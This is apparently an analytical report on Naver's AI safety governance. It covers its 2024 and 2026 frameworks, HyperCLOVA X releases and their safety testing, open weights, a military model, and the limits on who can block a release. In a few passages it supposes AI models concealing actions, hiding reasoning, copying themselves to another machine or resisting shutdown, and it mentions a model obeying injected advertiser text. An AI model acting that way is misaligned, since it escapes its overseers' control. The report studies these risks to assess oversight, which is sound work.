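The two companies also work closely together. Ha held a post in each. Naver's disaster drills, held at least four times a year, centre on Naver Cloud. Yun Sang-doo, the head of Naver Cloud's AI research lab, spoke for "Team Naver", Naver's name for itself and its affiliates, at a 2025 forum on AI safety in Seoul. If the parent's directors decided against a release, Naver Cloud would be very unlikely to defy them openly.

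Naver is more explicit about affiliates in its code of business ethics, which applies to their staff as well as its own. Naver has all of them sign an annual pledge to follow it. The framework contains no comparable arrangement. The board also made several decisions about subsidiaries in 2023, including new capital for the camera-app company Snow and the research company Naver Labs. Those decisions concerned the use of the parent's own money, and none of the listed resolutions required a subsidiary to release or withhold a product.

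The more realistic danger is that a finding never enters the parent's review process. Naver Cloud sells access to HyperCLOVA X to other companies. If its managers regarded a new version as an ordinary product update, they could test and release it without anyone thinking to tell the parent's working group or involve its board. The AI Safety Center, which Naver expanded and reorganised in March 2026, sets safety policy for all of Team Naver, so the parent should be harder to overlook. But Naver still does not explain in its account of the new structure how a decision by the parent's board binds Naver Cloud.

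### The Self-Regulation Committee

The Self-Regulation Committee also reviews Naver's work on AI. Naver set it up in 2023 with nine experts from different fields, all from outside the company. According to Naver, the committee checks whether the company is doing enough to protect users and improve services such as shopping, online communities and content, and makes the progress public.

AI Matters' *Naver Releases Annual Report on AI Safety and Commerce Improvements* summarises the committee's second annual report, which came out on 2 July, probably in 2025. The committee had met seven times since September 2023. Naver's AI safety framework was one of many subjects, along with faster payments to sellers, misleading interface designs, customer service and support for small businesses. The committee praised Naver's efforts overall but called for clearer principles of accountability and governance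 in AI safety, and for education to raise awareness and improve compliance.

That criticism carries some weight because it came from people Naver had chosen, who were otherwise favourable. It also fits the gaps in the reporting path, since Naver has not settled who must report a finding, when the working group must pass it on, or who chooses between the board and its committee. But AI Matters does not specify which responsibilities the critics found unclear, so they may have meant something else.

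The committee's opinions appear to be advisory. AI Matters says it makes recommendations, and neither AI Matters nor Naver mentions a duty to follow them or to explain rejecting them. Publication puts some pressure on Naver, since a recommendation it ignored could reappear in the next annual report, but that pressure works over months and on general policy. The committee is not on the path from the Future AI Center to the board, and neither account says it sees a model's test results before release. In the hypothetical case, its members might learn of the tester's finding only after customers were using the model, if at all.

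## HyperCLOVA X releases under the 2024 framework

In the two years after Naver published its framework, Naver Cloud introduced a reasoning model, several models that anyone can download and a model for military use. Each release was an opportunity to use the framework's review process, which runs from the Future AI Center to the board.

There is little public evidence that Naver applied its 2024 AI Safety Framework to HyperCLOVA X releases. Naver Cloud published technical reports on two reasoning models, in June 2025 and January 2026. In the main text of both, it mentions the company's AI ethics guidelines but not the framework, a quarterly review, a test for loss of control or a body that approved the release. Naver may have held reviews without publishing them, and engineers writing for other researchers may have seen no reason to describe internal governance. But both reports cover safety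 more briefly than Naver Cloud's April 2024 report, which had a full chapter on it.

### The safety tests of April 2024

Naver Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) covers two models, the larger HCX-L and the smaller HCX-S. Both ran on Naver's own servers, and customers used them through a chat service or an API. Naver Cloud listed nine kinds of output that the models should not produce, including hate speech, advice on crime, private information, misinformation and answers that could make users mistake the model for a person.

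Naver Cloud used the red team's scores and improved answers to train the HyperCLOVA X models. An attacker chose a topic and a method, such as role-play or a false premise, and sent the same message to several of the models at once. The attacker scored the answers and, if none was perfect, wrote a better one. The conversation continued from the most harmful answer for up to seven turns.

It also published these results:

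| Test | Design | HCX-L | HCX-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Multiple-choice questions that people often get wrong; higher is better | 69.52 | 64.14 |
| BOLD | Toxicity of text about social groups, from 0 to 1; lower is better | 0.0317 | 0.0320 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Share of toxic completions from 500 English prompts | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| KOLD | Share of toxic completions from 1,000 Korean prompts | 0.5% | 2.4% |
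| BBQ | Accuracy on English bias questions whose text does not contain the answer | 85.37% | 58.33% |
| KoBBQ | The same for Korean social biases | 73.74% | 39.50% |
| Red-team rating | Human scores from 0 (harmful) to 7 (safe), over 1,695 turns of conversation | 3.82 | 4.21 |
| Attack success | Share of successful attacks, using 305 prepared dialogues | 7.42% | 5.93% |

HCX-L, the larger model, did better than HCX-S on every automatic test but worse on both tests with human attackers. The public heard mainly about the automatic tests. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* gave HCX-L's score as 67.32, six to seven points above Meta's LLaMA 2. This score is the TruthfulQA score multiplied by one minus the BOLD toxicity score. If the largest LLaMA 2 model had matched HCX-L's toxicity score, it would still have trailed by 5.3 points,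 so more than three-quarters of the lead came from answering TruthfulQA's trick questions correctly. Someone deciding on a release would have learned more from the red team, which rated HCX-L at 4.23, below both HCX-S and GPT-4.

All of these tests check for harmful, false or biased answers. None measures whether a model could guide someone through making a biochemical weapon, break into a computer network or copy itself to another machine, which are the framework's main examples of severe danger. There was therefore no published baseline for these abilities when Naver adopted the framework.

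The report also doesn't establish that testing came before release. HyperCLOVA X had been available since August 2023, eight months before Naver Cloud published the results, and the safety chapter sets no score that would have kept a model from being released. The Asia Business Daily noted that Microsoft reportedly required its red team to review products built on generative AI before release. The newspaper said Naver's red team dated from the first half of 2021 but described no such rule at the company.

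The public red-teaming challenge that the Ministry of Science and ICT hosted on 11 April 2024 was broader than Naver's own testing. About 700 members of the public attacked models from Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and FortyTwoMaru. One of the seven harm areas, cyberattacks, is close to a dangerous capability, but getting a chatbot to give advice on an attack is a weaker test than asking it to carry one out in a controlled environment. The newspaper gave no results for individual companies. A Naver official said the company planned more red-teaming with outside research groups, including academics.

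### What Naver Cloud published after June 2024

Most of the later releases were open-weight models. Naver Cloud published their parameters on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, so anyone could download them and run the models without Naver's servers. The main sources are *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), all by Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X team. The source for the military model is a short entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Naver Cloud Unveils Lightweight AI Model for Military Applications in South Korea*. An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present it as an official view, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from Naver.

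| Model | Date | Access | Published safety evidence | Framework, quarterly review, loss-of-control test or approving body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED 0.5B and SEED Vision Instruct 3B | By June 2025 | Open, on Hugging Face | No results in the THINK report | No mention in the THINK report |
| THINK | June 2025 | Smaller open version planned | Methods, but no scores in the main text | No mention in the main text |
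| 32B Think | January 2026 | Open weights, custom licence | Ethics guidelines and harmlessness training, but no scores in the main text | No mention in the main text |
| 8B Omni | January 2026 | Open weights, custom licence | None in the account of training or the main results | No mention in the account of training |
| SEED 4B | Unveiled June 2026 | Not given in the OECD entry | None in the OECD entry | No mention in the OECD entry |

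THINK was the first HyperCLOVA X model built mainly for reasoning, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Naver Cloud lists filtered data, red-teaming, refusal sampling and policy tuning as its safety measures. It also had a language model score some training examples for helpfulness and safety, and dropped those with low scores. But it warns that it cannot fully guarantee harmless output and that answers may be toxic or biased. Without safety scores for the model, a director could not tell whether THINK was safer than the 2024 models.

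Naver Cloud wrote less about safety for 32B Think, although this model could do more by itself. It trained the model to use software tools, repair code and recover from its own errors. In training, software-engineering tasks took an average of 40 turns, compared with 11 for general tasks. The model scored 21.8 on Terminal Bench 1.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Two models of similar size, EXAONE 4.0 32B and Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored 10.0 and 11.3.

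Terminal Bench measures performance, so Naver Cloud reports a higher score as good news. A reviewer assessing loss-of-control risk could also use the score, since a model that cannot complete long tasks alone is unlikely to escape human control. 32B Think scored only 9.9 on 47 harder tasks, which is some reassurance. But the test does not measure whether a model would conceal an action or resist a shutdown, and Naver Cloud doesn't present the score as evidence of safety.

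The model's written reasoning could have helped such a reviewer. When Naver Cloud trained THINK and 32B Think on human preferences, it scored only the final answer. There is a good reason to do this, since a model penalized for alarming reasoning might learn to hide it. But it also makes a polite answer weak evidence about the reasoning behind it, and neither report's main text describes a safety check of that reasoning.

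8B Omni raises a different misuse risk. It accepts and produces text, images and sound. It can remove objects from pictures, and its speech component can extract the characteristics of a person's voice from a recording. Thirty listeners rated its Korean speech at 4.22, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 4.20. Impersonation is the obvious worry, but the published speech results cover only quality and accuracy. After the initial training phase, Naver Cloud trained the model on examples of good responses, but it does not mention harmlessness or red-teaming in its account of that training.

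### Whether the review schedule applied

The framework's sixfold trigger probably did not require an early review of 32B Think, if Naver measures performance by training compute. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Naver Cloud did not publish THINK's size, but it compared THINK with "similarly sized" models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, and trained it on 7 trillion tokens in the first two stages. The smallest of those sizes gives:

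6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

Six times that is about 3.5 × 10²⁴, which a model with 32 billion parameters would need roughly 18 trillion tokens to reach. Naver Cloud used 6 trillion in the first of four stages for 32B Think and gives no totals for the other three, which would have needed to add 12 trillion to reach that level. A scheduled review of this model would therefore most likely have come from the quarterly cycle.

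Whether HyperCLOVA X 32B Think was due a scheduled loss-of-control review depends on whether Naver counted it as frontier AI. Naver Cloud's paper *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* uses "frontier" for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 235B, the larger models to which it compares Naver's own. This is an engineer's description, not a ruling under the framework. But if Naver's reviewers used the word the same way, 32B Think would have had no scheduled loss-of-control review.

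The smaller SEED models show another weakness of using training compute as a trigger. Naver Cloud made SEED 0.5B by pruning, which removes less important parameters, and distillation, which transfers what a large model has learned to a small one. It says training SEED 0.5B cost about 39 times less than training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model of similar size. A distilled model can gain abilities from a much larger one with little new compute. SEED 0.5B is probably too small for this to matter much, but Naver Cloud planned to use the same method on THINK.

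### Why open weights make the release decision more important

When a model runs on Naver's servers, the company can watch for misuse, block an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. In April 2024, Naver Cloud said it was monitoring HyperCLOVA X for unforeseen risks and updating its list of harms. But once someone has downloaded the weights, Naver cannot see what they ask the model to do, and they can keep an old copy after Naver issues a safer one. They can also retrain the model to answer requests it originally refused.

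Naver recognised part of this problem two months after publishing the framework. In discussing loss-of-control risk, it wrote that indiscriminate use was difficult to monitor because frontier capabilities were available through open source.

Open weights also weaken most of the outcomes in the risk assessment matrix:

- Naver cannot monitor a low-risk general model after deployment except through public reports of misuse.
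- It cannot keep a special-purpose model to authorised users, because any of them could pass on a copy.
- It can hold back a general model until safeguards reduce the risk, but users may be able to remove those safeguards later.
- It can still refuse to release a high-risk model.

The last of these works only before publication. If the working group learned of a serious fault after launch, the board could stop further downloads from Naver's page, but it could not recall existing copies. The custom licences for 32B Think and 8B Omni permit commercial use under specified conditions. They give Naver a legal claim against a company that breaks the terms, but they would do little to deter an anonymous attacker.

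There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. Outside researchers can test the model without Naver's permission, and Korean companies and universities can build on it. A more direct defence is that withholding 32B Think might have prevented little harm, because someone planning to misuse a 32-billion-parameter model could already have downloaded one of the comparable open models that Naver Cloud tested it against.

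This defence is persuasive for general knowledge, where 32B Think scored 87.7 on the English test MMLU and EXAONE scored 89.9. It is weaker where Naver Cloud claims an advance. The model scored about twice as high as its open rivals on Terminal Bench, and 87.4 on a test of Korean knowledge and culture on which EXAONE scored 64.3. A review before release should therefore have examined automated computer intrusion and convincing Korean-language fraud most closely. Naver Cloud chose the comparison models, so the model's lead over everything already available may have been smaller than in these comparisons.

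### The military model

According to the OECD entry, SEED 4B is a small multimodal model optimised for military use in South Korea. Naver Cloud designed it to analyse information in real time on equipment such as drones and tactical vehicles. The entry classes the model as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly cause harm but has not been shown to do so, and lists death and injury among the possible harms. The entry describes planned deployment and does not establish that the armed forces were already using the model.

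Under the 2024 matrix, a model optimised for military use would presumably count as special-purpose, so Naver could restrict it to authorised users or decline to deploy it.

The case for authorised use is that the armed forces are an identifiable customer with their own chain of command, and that the OECD entry lists the model's task as recognition and object detection. A system that labels vehicles in a video for a human analyst might need only modest safeguards. But if a drone used the same labels to choose a target, one mistake could kill someone. The need for safeguards therefore depends on what the military connects to the model and whether a person must approve each action. On a drone, the model would also run outside Naver's servers, so Naver would find it as hard to monitor as an open-weight model.

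More basically, the matrix fits poorly with harm from the model's intended use. Naver defines misuse risk partly as use of AI against its original purpose, and this model's purpose is military. A soldier who used it as intended would not be misusing it in that sense, however dangerous the result. The matrix would clearly cover theft of the model or someone else's use of it against civilians, but only Naver's general duty to assess risks would cover harm from the intended use.

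The OECD entry does not mention the matrix or an internal review, so it does not show whether Naver put SEED 4B in one of the four cells, or which one. Restricting the model to the armed forces would be consistent with the authorised-users cell, but an ordinary defence contract could impose the same restriction without any safety review.

In July 2026 Naver Cloud also signed an agreement with a research center at Korea University to develop military AI. OECD's *Naver Cloud and Korea University Partner to Develop Military AI Systems*, another AI-written entry, describes the agreement as covering command, control and battlefield awareness. Software that helps a commander decide what to do would fit the high-need column better than software that only recognises objects.

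### The end of the Future AI Center

The first unit in the 2024 process changed during the same period, when Ha Jung-woo left for South Korea's presidential office in 2025. It remains unclear whether his departure ended the conflict between leading the center and developing models, because that depends on who succeeded him and whether that person also had a development role.

The handover to the AI Safety Center most likely happened in March 2026, when Naver created the new unit, although Naver could have closed the older center before then or kept it briefly afterwards.

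The January 2026 reports on 32B Think and 8B Omni came out after Ha left and before the new center was created. If a tester had found a serious fault in either model, the framework would have sent the finding to a unit that had lost its first head and would soon be replaced. That unit may have worked normally under someone else, but this was a poor time for responsibility to be unclear, because Naver could not take back either model's weights.

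SEED 4B followed in June 2026. The AI Safety Center existed by then, but Naver did not publish ASF 2.0 until 7 July. When Naver Cloud unveiled its military model, the published framework still directed risk findings to the Future AI Center.

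## The AI Safety Center and the 2026 framework

In February 2026, Yoo Bong-seok became Naver's Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer (CRO), the executive in charge of policy and risk management. Naver created the AI Safety Center inside his organisation in March. ASF 2.0 followed on 7 July, and on 16 September Naver published an AI Safety Progress Report on how it had applied the new framework.

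### The AI Safety Center

Won Seong-jae heads the center, according to 정's article on the Progress Report in the Korean news outlet Newspim. The center is part of the CRO's organisation, so Won reports through Yoo. The Asia Business Daily reported that the Future AI Center was directly under the chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, so the new center is at least one step further from her.

ASF 2.0 does not give the center's staff size. The size matters because the center has to guide every Naver team that builds an AI service. A handful of people could write good guidance but could not examine many services closely.

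The new position also has advantages. Ha ran the safety center and a development center at the same time, whereas Naver describes the AI Safety Center as dedicated to safety. Yoo's organisation is also responsible for general risk management, so a worrying finding starts closer to the people who prepare risk matters for the board.

### Three layers of responsibility

In ASF 2.0, Naver divides responsibility for AI safety among three layers:

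- Service operations teams apply the framework. They follow the AI Safety Center's guidance when they plan and run AI services and when they develop models.
- The CRO, with the risk management working group, and the AI Safety Center manage the work and support the teams.
- The board, or its risk management committee, oversees AI safety and makes the final decisions.

The first layer improves on the 2024 governance structure, which began with the Future AI Center and gave product teams no stated role. Those teams now have to apply the framework themselves. The layer includes model development, so the developers of HyperCLOVA X must also apply the framework before anyone builds a service on their model.

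The middle layer is less clear than the one it replaced. In 2024 the working group decided which issues to take to the board. ASF 2.0 still names the group but describes only the center's role in this layer. Naver lists who is responsible at each level but doesn't explain how a finding moves up. If a tester found a dangerous ability in a new model shortly before launch, the center would be the obvious place to report it, but the working group might still choose what the directors hear, or Yoo might decide alone.

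Many companies organise risk control in three similar lines, but the third is usually an internal audit department that checks the other two and reports to the board. In ASF 2.0, Naver makes the board the third line and gives internal audit no role. The directors therefore depend on the middle layer both for the findings and for assurance that the process worked.

### How independent the center is

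Naver states that the center, as a dedicated organisation, "maintains its independence" while supporting and training the service teams, but it does not define independence. The organisation chart shows that the center's staff work on safety rather than product targets and do not belong to the teams they advise. Both conditions would have helped the Future AI Center under Ha.

ASF 2.0 lacks the other usual parts of independence. It does not give Won a direct line to the directors, protect him from removal, or guarantee him a budget, access to models or the right to order a test. Naver's compliance officer, by comparison, reports to the board. If Won concluded that a model was unsafe and Yoo thought the concern exaggerated, ASF 2.0 would give Won no way to reach the board except through Yoo. Yoo's layer also contains the working group, so one executive could influence both the finding and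 whether the board hears of it.

Still, Yoo probably has less to gain from an early launch than an executive who runs a product, and the 2024 framework named no executive. The center is independent of the service teams, but its independence from senior management depends on Yoo's goodwill.

Outsiders could make up for some of this. Naver says it seeks advice from independent external experts in safety evaluations and "key decision-making processes", which it had not promised in 2024. It does not name the experts, say which decisions they see or commit to publishing their advice. *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* (유, 2026) reported in October that Naver and its rival Kakao combine self-assessment with external verification. The report describes both companies in general terms and does not establish that an outsider tested a particular Naver service before its launch.

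### Nine categories of risk

Naver classifies risks in ASF 2.0 by who could suffer and what they could lose. It names three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). Together they form nine categories, which Naver publishes without examples. For an AI shopping assistant, they might include these:

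| | Users | Members of society | AI service ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Life and physical safety** | It recommends a dangerous dose of a supplement | It helps someone plan an attack | It gives a delivery rider dangerous instructions |
| **Economic value** | It orders the wrong product at the user's expense | It writes a fraud aimed at people who never used it | It wrongly tells shoppers that a seller's goods are faulty |
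| **Unjust discrimination** | It offers worse deals to one group of customers | It repeats a slur about people from one region | It hides certain sellers without a valid reason |

The classification usefully includes people who never chose to use the service, and a product team can go through its categories without AI expertise. The sellers' column matters at Naver because its search and shopping services can determine which businesses customers see. But Naver does not define the ecosystem, so including sellers in it is an interpretation. Privacy, one of the five AI Ethics Principles, is also missing from the protected values.

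Dangers that appear before anyone is harmed are harder to classify. If a model copied itself to another machine during a test and concealed the attempt, no user would lose money and nobody would be injured. A reviewer could still classify the behaviour under "members of society" by arguing that it threatened lives in the long run. The 2024 framework did not require that argument because it had a separate category for loss of control.

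### The new impact matrix

The second tool in ASF 2.0 is the AI Impact Assessment Matrix. A reviewer first decides whether a service belongs to the general domain or a special domain, meaning an area of "high-impact AI" under South Korea's AI Basic Act. For general-domain services, the reviewer then considers whether the scope is broad or narrow. The last criterion is the expected impact on the protected groups and values.

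The result is again four cells, and even the labels are familiar. In the Korean version of the 2024 framework, Naver had already graded the cells by "AI service risk" as low, present or high. The English version of ASF 2.0 has low, notable and high AI service risk. What changed is the action that follows:

| Cell | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Special, high | Do not deploy | Assess impact before launch and continue safety evaluations afterwards |
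| Special, low | Provide only to authorised users | Establish suitable safety measures in advance |
| General, high | Withhold until further measures reduce the risk | Establish suitable safety measures in advance |
| General, low | Deploy and monitor | Establish safety measures, then respond and improve after launch |

The most important change in the text is in the first row, where an assessment has replaced the ban. The instruction to continue evaluations afterwards implies that a launch will follow. Naver does not say what happens if the assessment goes badly.

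There is a good case for this change because the cell now contains different things. The 2024 example of a special area was biochemical development, and Naver called the combination of special purpose and high need for safeguards theoretical. The new special domain comes from a law that covers everyday fields such as medical care. Requiring an assessment before launch is sensible for a service that helps hospital staff, while banning every high-impact service in those fields would block useful products that a company can make safe enough.

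But Naver could have moved those services into a cell with an assessment and kept a separate ban for systems too dangerous to release. The third row is also weaker than before. It still requires safety measures "in advance" of launch, but the 2024 framework required Naver to wait until the measures had reduced the risk sufficiently. A team could now set up a filter, find that it worked badly and still meet the requirement.

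Elsewhere in ASF 2.0, Naver says it uses safety evaluation results to determine whether a service "meets our safety standards". This implies that a service can fail, but the document includes neither the standards nor the consequence of failing them.

The bottom row is slightly stricter than in 2024, because even a low-risk service now needs safety measures before launch.

Naver's table pairs broad scope with high impact and narrow scope with low impact, so it has no clear place for a narrow service that could do great harm, such as a chatbot that only talks to people in emotional distress. Under Naver's explanation, that chatbot would probably fall in the notable-risk cell, which covers general services with a high expected impact whatever their scope. A broad service with low impact fits neither the table nor the explanation well.

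### CHEC 2.0

Naver applies the categories and the matrix through CHEC 2.0, the new version of its consultation procedure. This fulfills its 2024 promise to build its safety framework into CHEC. Besides ethics, CHEC 2.0 covers the safety of models and services and what Naver tells users about AI-generated content.

Like the original, the procedure runs from planning until after launch. The AI Safety Center gives the service team guidance, the team applies it, and the two work together to reach the level of safety that society expects. *네이버, AI탭 안전성까지 챙긴다…‘ASF 2.0’ 공개* (박, The Herald Business) describes it as an internal procedure that checks ethics and safety during planning, design, development and launch.

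CHEC 2.0 clearly improves coverage. Under the original CHEC, it was unclear who had to start a consultation. Naver says it uses the new procedure to track how AI is used "across all services", so the center should know about a service even if its team has no doubts to raise. However, the name still includes "consultation", and Naver describes guidance and collaboration without mentioning approval.

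The center is supposed to add newly identified risks to the classification. For example, if users found a way to make a shopping agent recommend counterfeit goods, the center could add that risk, and other teams would have to consider it. This is a practical benefit of having one unit work with every team.

### What else changed between the two texts

The remaining differences concern what Naver reviews, when it does so and who takes part:

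| Subject | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | AI systems, both models and services | AI services, including those that combine several models |
| Loss-of-control risk | A defined category with its own scale | No category |
| Misuse risk | Biochemical weapons and use against a system's purpose | Part of the nine service-risk categories; no biochemical example |
| Regular review | Every three months for frontier AI | Ongoing evaluation, with no interval |
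| Early review | After a sixfold rise in performance | No trigger |
| Special area | Chosen by Naver, with biochemical development as the example | High-impact areas under the AI Basic Act |
| Safety unit | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center |
| Working group | Decides what goes to the board | Named, without a stated task |
| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | The same |
| Outside bodies named | Include the Frontier Model Forum, UN and OECD | Include Korea's AI Safety Institute, the telecoms standards body TTA and the UN Global Compact |

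Naver says the new categories build on the misuse risks in its 2024 framework. It does not mention loss-of-control risk, the other half of that framework. ASF 2.0 uses the word "frontier" only to describe the earlier framework's purpose, and it does not mention HyperCLOVA X.

Korean reports of the launch are consistent with this. 박 (2026), in *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개*, reported for ZDNet Korea that Naver had divided a single criterion centred on performance into context, use case and impact. 아시아투데이's *네이버, AI 안전성 체계 ‘ASF 2.0’ 공개…서비스 중심 관리* gives the same account. In the 2024 framework, performance was a criterion only for the loss-of-control scale, not for the misuse matrix, so replacing it means removing the sixfold trigger, although neither article says so.

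### Whether the 2024 framework remains in force

Naver has not said whether ASF 2.0 cancels the earlier text. If it does not, the three-month cycle and the rule against deploying high-risk systems still apply to HyperCLOVA X.

Some evidence suggests that they do. ASF 2.0 contains no clause repealing the 2024 framework. The reissued 2024 documents list the AI Safety Center as their manager and carry no notice that they have been replaced, and Naver's technology blog kept its copy online after July 2026. Naver also presents the change as an expansion from models to services. Newspim's 정 describes ASF 2.0 as covering the performance and risk level of models as well as the protection of users.

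The evidence that ASF 2.0 replaced the 2024 framework is stronger. Naver now calls the 2024 framework "ASF Beta", which suggests a trial version, and writes about it in the past tense. The number 2.0 suggests a successor, and Naver says it has turned the existing governance structure into the three layers. Under the reissued 2024 documents, AI risks still go to the Future AI Center, so nobody could follow those documents literally alongside ASF 2.0. If Naver wanted both frameworks to apply, it would have had to say which matrix prevails, because one could forbid the release of a special-purpose system while the other required an assessment of it.

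Most likely, ASF 2.0 has replaced the 2024 framework and Naver keeps the old text online for reference. An employee who wanted to delay a model could still quote the old rule, but a manager could answer that it belonged to a beta version.

### Naver's reasons for the change

Song Dae-seop, Naver's AI safety policy leader, presented ASF 2.0 on 8 July at the Seoul Forum on AI Safety. He and the framework give three reasons for shifting its focus from models to services.

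Naver is building AI into its existing services, a strategy it calls On-Service AI. The same model can be harmless in one service and dangerous in another. A wrong answer about tomorrow's rain does little harm, but a wrong answer about medicine could kill someone. Testing the model alone cannot capture that difference, which is a strong argument for reviewing services.

The company also combines several models, both its own and other developers'. One might interpret a request, another search for products and a third write the answer. Each could pass its own test while the combination failed, for instance if the last model treated an advertiser's text as an instruction. The 2024 framework focused on Naver's own most capable models, so it was poorly suited to assessing these combinations.

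The third reason is the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Naver borrows the Act's high-impact areas so that its teams have one definition to apply instead of two. But a use outside the Act's list falls into the general domain, however dangerous it is.

All three reasons support adding a review of services, but none supports ending the review of models. Naver writes that safety reviews must go "beyond individual models to also examine" their combinations, which makes sense only if somebody still reviews each model.

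Naver's business strategy offers a better case for dropping the frontier rules. Lee (2026), in *If You Don't Know, Just Ask*, reported that Naver was concentrating on combining AI with its own services rather than competing with the largest technology companies over general-purpose models. If Naver is not near the frontier, the center may protect more people by working on fraud and bad medical advice than by searching every quarter for signs that Naver's models could disempower humanity. The 2024 scale was also weak because it had no test or threshold.

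Two months after ASF 2.0, however, Han (2026) reported in *Naver AI Is Defensive, LG Corp. AI Is Offensive* that Naver and LG were combining HyperCLOVA X with LG's ExaOne for two cybersecurity systems in the 700-billion-parameter class. The project involves 830 terabytes of security data and 4,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train large models. Small and medium-sized security companies are to get access through programming interfaces. Attackers could also use an AI system that is good at finding weaknesses for defenders.

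The 2024 trigger might well have caught such a model. If the developers trained it on as much text as HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, which has 32 billion parameters, the ratio of their training compute would be:

700 ÷ 32 ≈ 22

That is well above six. The calculation assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every word, which many very large models do not. With the same amount of text, it would need to use more than 192 billion parameters (6 × 32 billion) at a time to reach a sixfold rise. Even below that level, the quarterly cycle would have applied if Naver counted the model as frontier AI.

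Under ASF 2.0, neither rule triggers a review. The security service belongs to the general domain unless the AI Basic Act puts it in a high-impact area. In the general domain, the strictest instruction is to establish safety measures in advance. The center may still examine the model as part of the "continuous flow, from the model to the service" that Naver assigns to it. But Naver no longer has a fixed point for checking whether a much more capable model has become dangerous in itself. Its current framework also has no rule matching its promise in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks it could not contain.

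That is a poor exchange, because Naver could have kept a short list of dangerous capabilities to test for before releasing any unusually large model, and applied the new matrix to everything else.

### How Naver applied the process to AI Tab

AI Tab, a conversational search service, is Naver's main example of CHEC 2.0 in use. It works out what a user is looking for, recommends products and places, and connects the user to shopping and booking. Naver released a beta version in April 2026 and the full service in June. The Herald Business reported that AI Tab passed four million cumulative users about two months after the beta release, and that users clicked on more than 20% of its product cards and more than 20% of its place cards.

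Naver says it checked AI Tab's safety under CHEC 2.0 at every stage from design to launch. This is harder to interpret because Naver created the AI Safety Center only about a month before the beta, and a search service of this size was probably in design well before then. Naver also did not present CHEC 2.0 publicly until July. Either it used a draft of the procedure early in the year, or it later gave the new name to checks that had begun under the original CHEC. Neither would be improper, but only the first would show that the new center shaped the service from the beginning.

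It is also unclear whether Naver finished the checks before the April beta or only before the June launch. If it was only before June, up to four million people had tried the service before its review was complete. A beta can reveal faults that no test would find, but users who make a booking through one face the same risks as later customers.

AI Tab would presumably count as a general service with broad scope in the impact matrix, which would have required Naver to establish safety measures in advance, but Naver has not confirmed that classification. The published accounts don't mention any measures the center asked for, disagreements with the service team or features that changed because of the review. They support the claim that a review took place, but give little information about how demanding it was.

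Naver's plans for AI Tab would be a better test of the new rules. Edaily's Lee reported in July that the company intended to extend the service to real estate and health in the second half of 2026. If the health functions fall within a high-impact area and their expected impact is high, Naver would have to carry out an impact assessment before launching them. Even a published summary would show what such an assessment contains.

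### The AI Safety Progress Report

The Progress Report of 16 September turns the nine broad categories into something testers can use. Newspim's 정 describes two tools from it. N-ARTI (NAVER AI Risk Taxonomy & Identification) divides the risks of AI services into 110 items, which teams can use to build guardrails that keep a service's answers within limits Naver has set. N-ASET (NAVER AI Safety Evaluation Toolkit) rates an AI service's answers for harmfulness and usability.

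Rating both usability and harmfulness is sensible, because a chatbot that refused every question would be useless but would still do well on a test of harm alone. For a release decision, though, the center needs to know whether a good usability score can make up for a bad harmfulness score, and the published description does not specify this. Rating answers is also only part of assessing a service that connects people to purchases and bookings, since an agent could explain a booking politely and then make the wrong one.

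The headline of 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) adds that Naver verified 10,000 cases. It does not specify whether a case is a question, an answer or a whole conversation, or how many cases concerned AI Tab. If the cases were 10,000 independent tests spread evenly over the 110 items, each item would have had about 91. Even with no failures in 91 tests, that item's true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With no failures in all 10,000, the overall rate could be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, if four million users each asked one question, 1,200 would get a bad answer.

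This calculation is only a guide to scale, since testers usually ask harder questions than ordinary users. It still shows why the number of failures matters as much as the number of tests. Newspim reports no failure count or pass mark and mentions no launch that Naver changed or delayed. Naver's report may contain some of these details, but the examples 정 selects are about disclosure, such as telling users of the shopping agent and weather service that they are dealing with AI.

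It is also unclear whether the 110 items and the evaluation toolkit existed in time for AI Tab. The service came out in June, and Naver presented both tools in September. If the center finished them over the summer, the reviewers who cleared AI Tab for launch worked with something less precise.

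## Whether any body can block a release

A company can have a rule against releasing dangerous models and a board with the final word, and still have nobody who can stop a particular launch. Four things need to be kept apart:

- a rule that Naver must not deploy a system with a certain risk
- authority to take the final decision
- power to hold the release until that decision
- a recorded use of that power

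If a model is due for release three weeks before the directors next meet, their authority is of little use unless someone holds the release until then. They cannot recall a model once it is out with open weights. A rule restricting releases applies only after someone has judged the model dangerous enough. It also matters whether a body has blocked a release before, because an untested power may fail the first time a determined team resists it.

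### The four tests applied to Naver

The two frameworks differ most on the first test. Naver addresses the 2024 framework to everyone who develops or deploys its AI systems, and the framework's matrix forbids some releases. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) contains no such ban. The results on the other three tests are almost the same.

| Body | Rule against release | Final decision | Hold until the decision | Recorded use |
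|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Service team** | 2024: must withhold some systems. 2026: no ban | No | No stated power, but it can postpone its own launch | None published |
| **Safety unit** | 2024: same ban, with no stated part in applying it. 2026: no ban; guides the teams | No | No stated power | None published |
| **Working group or CRO** | 2024: same ban; the group chooses what the board hears. 2026: no ban; management and support | No | No stated power | None published |
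| **Chief executive** | 2024: same ban. 2026: no ban. No stated task in either | No | No stated power, but she could probably order a delay | None published |
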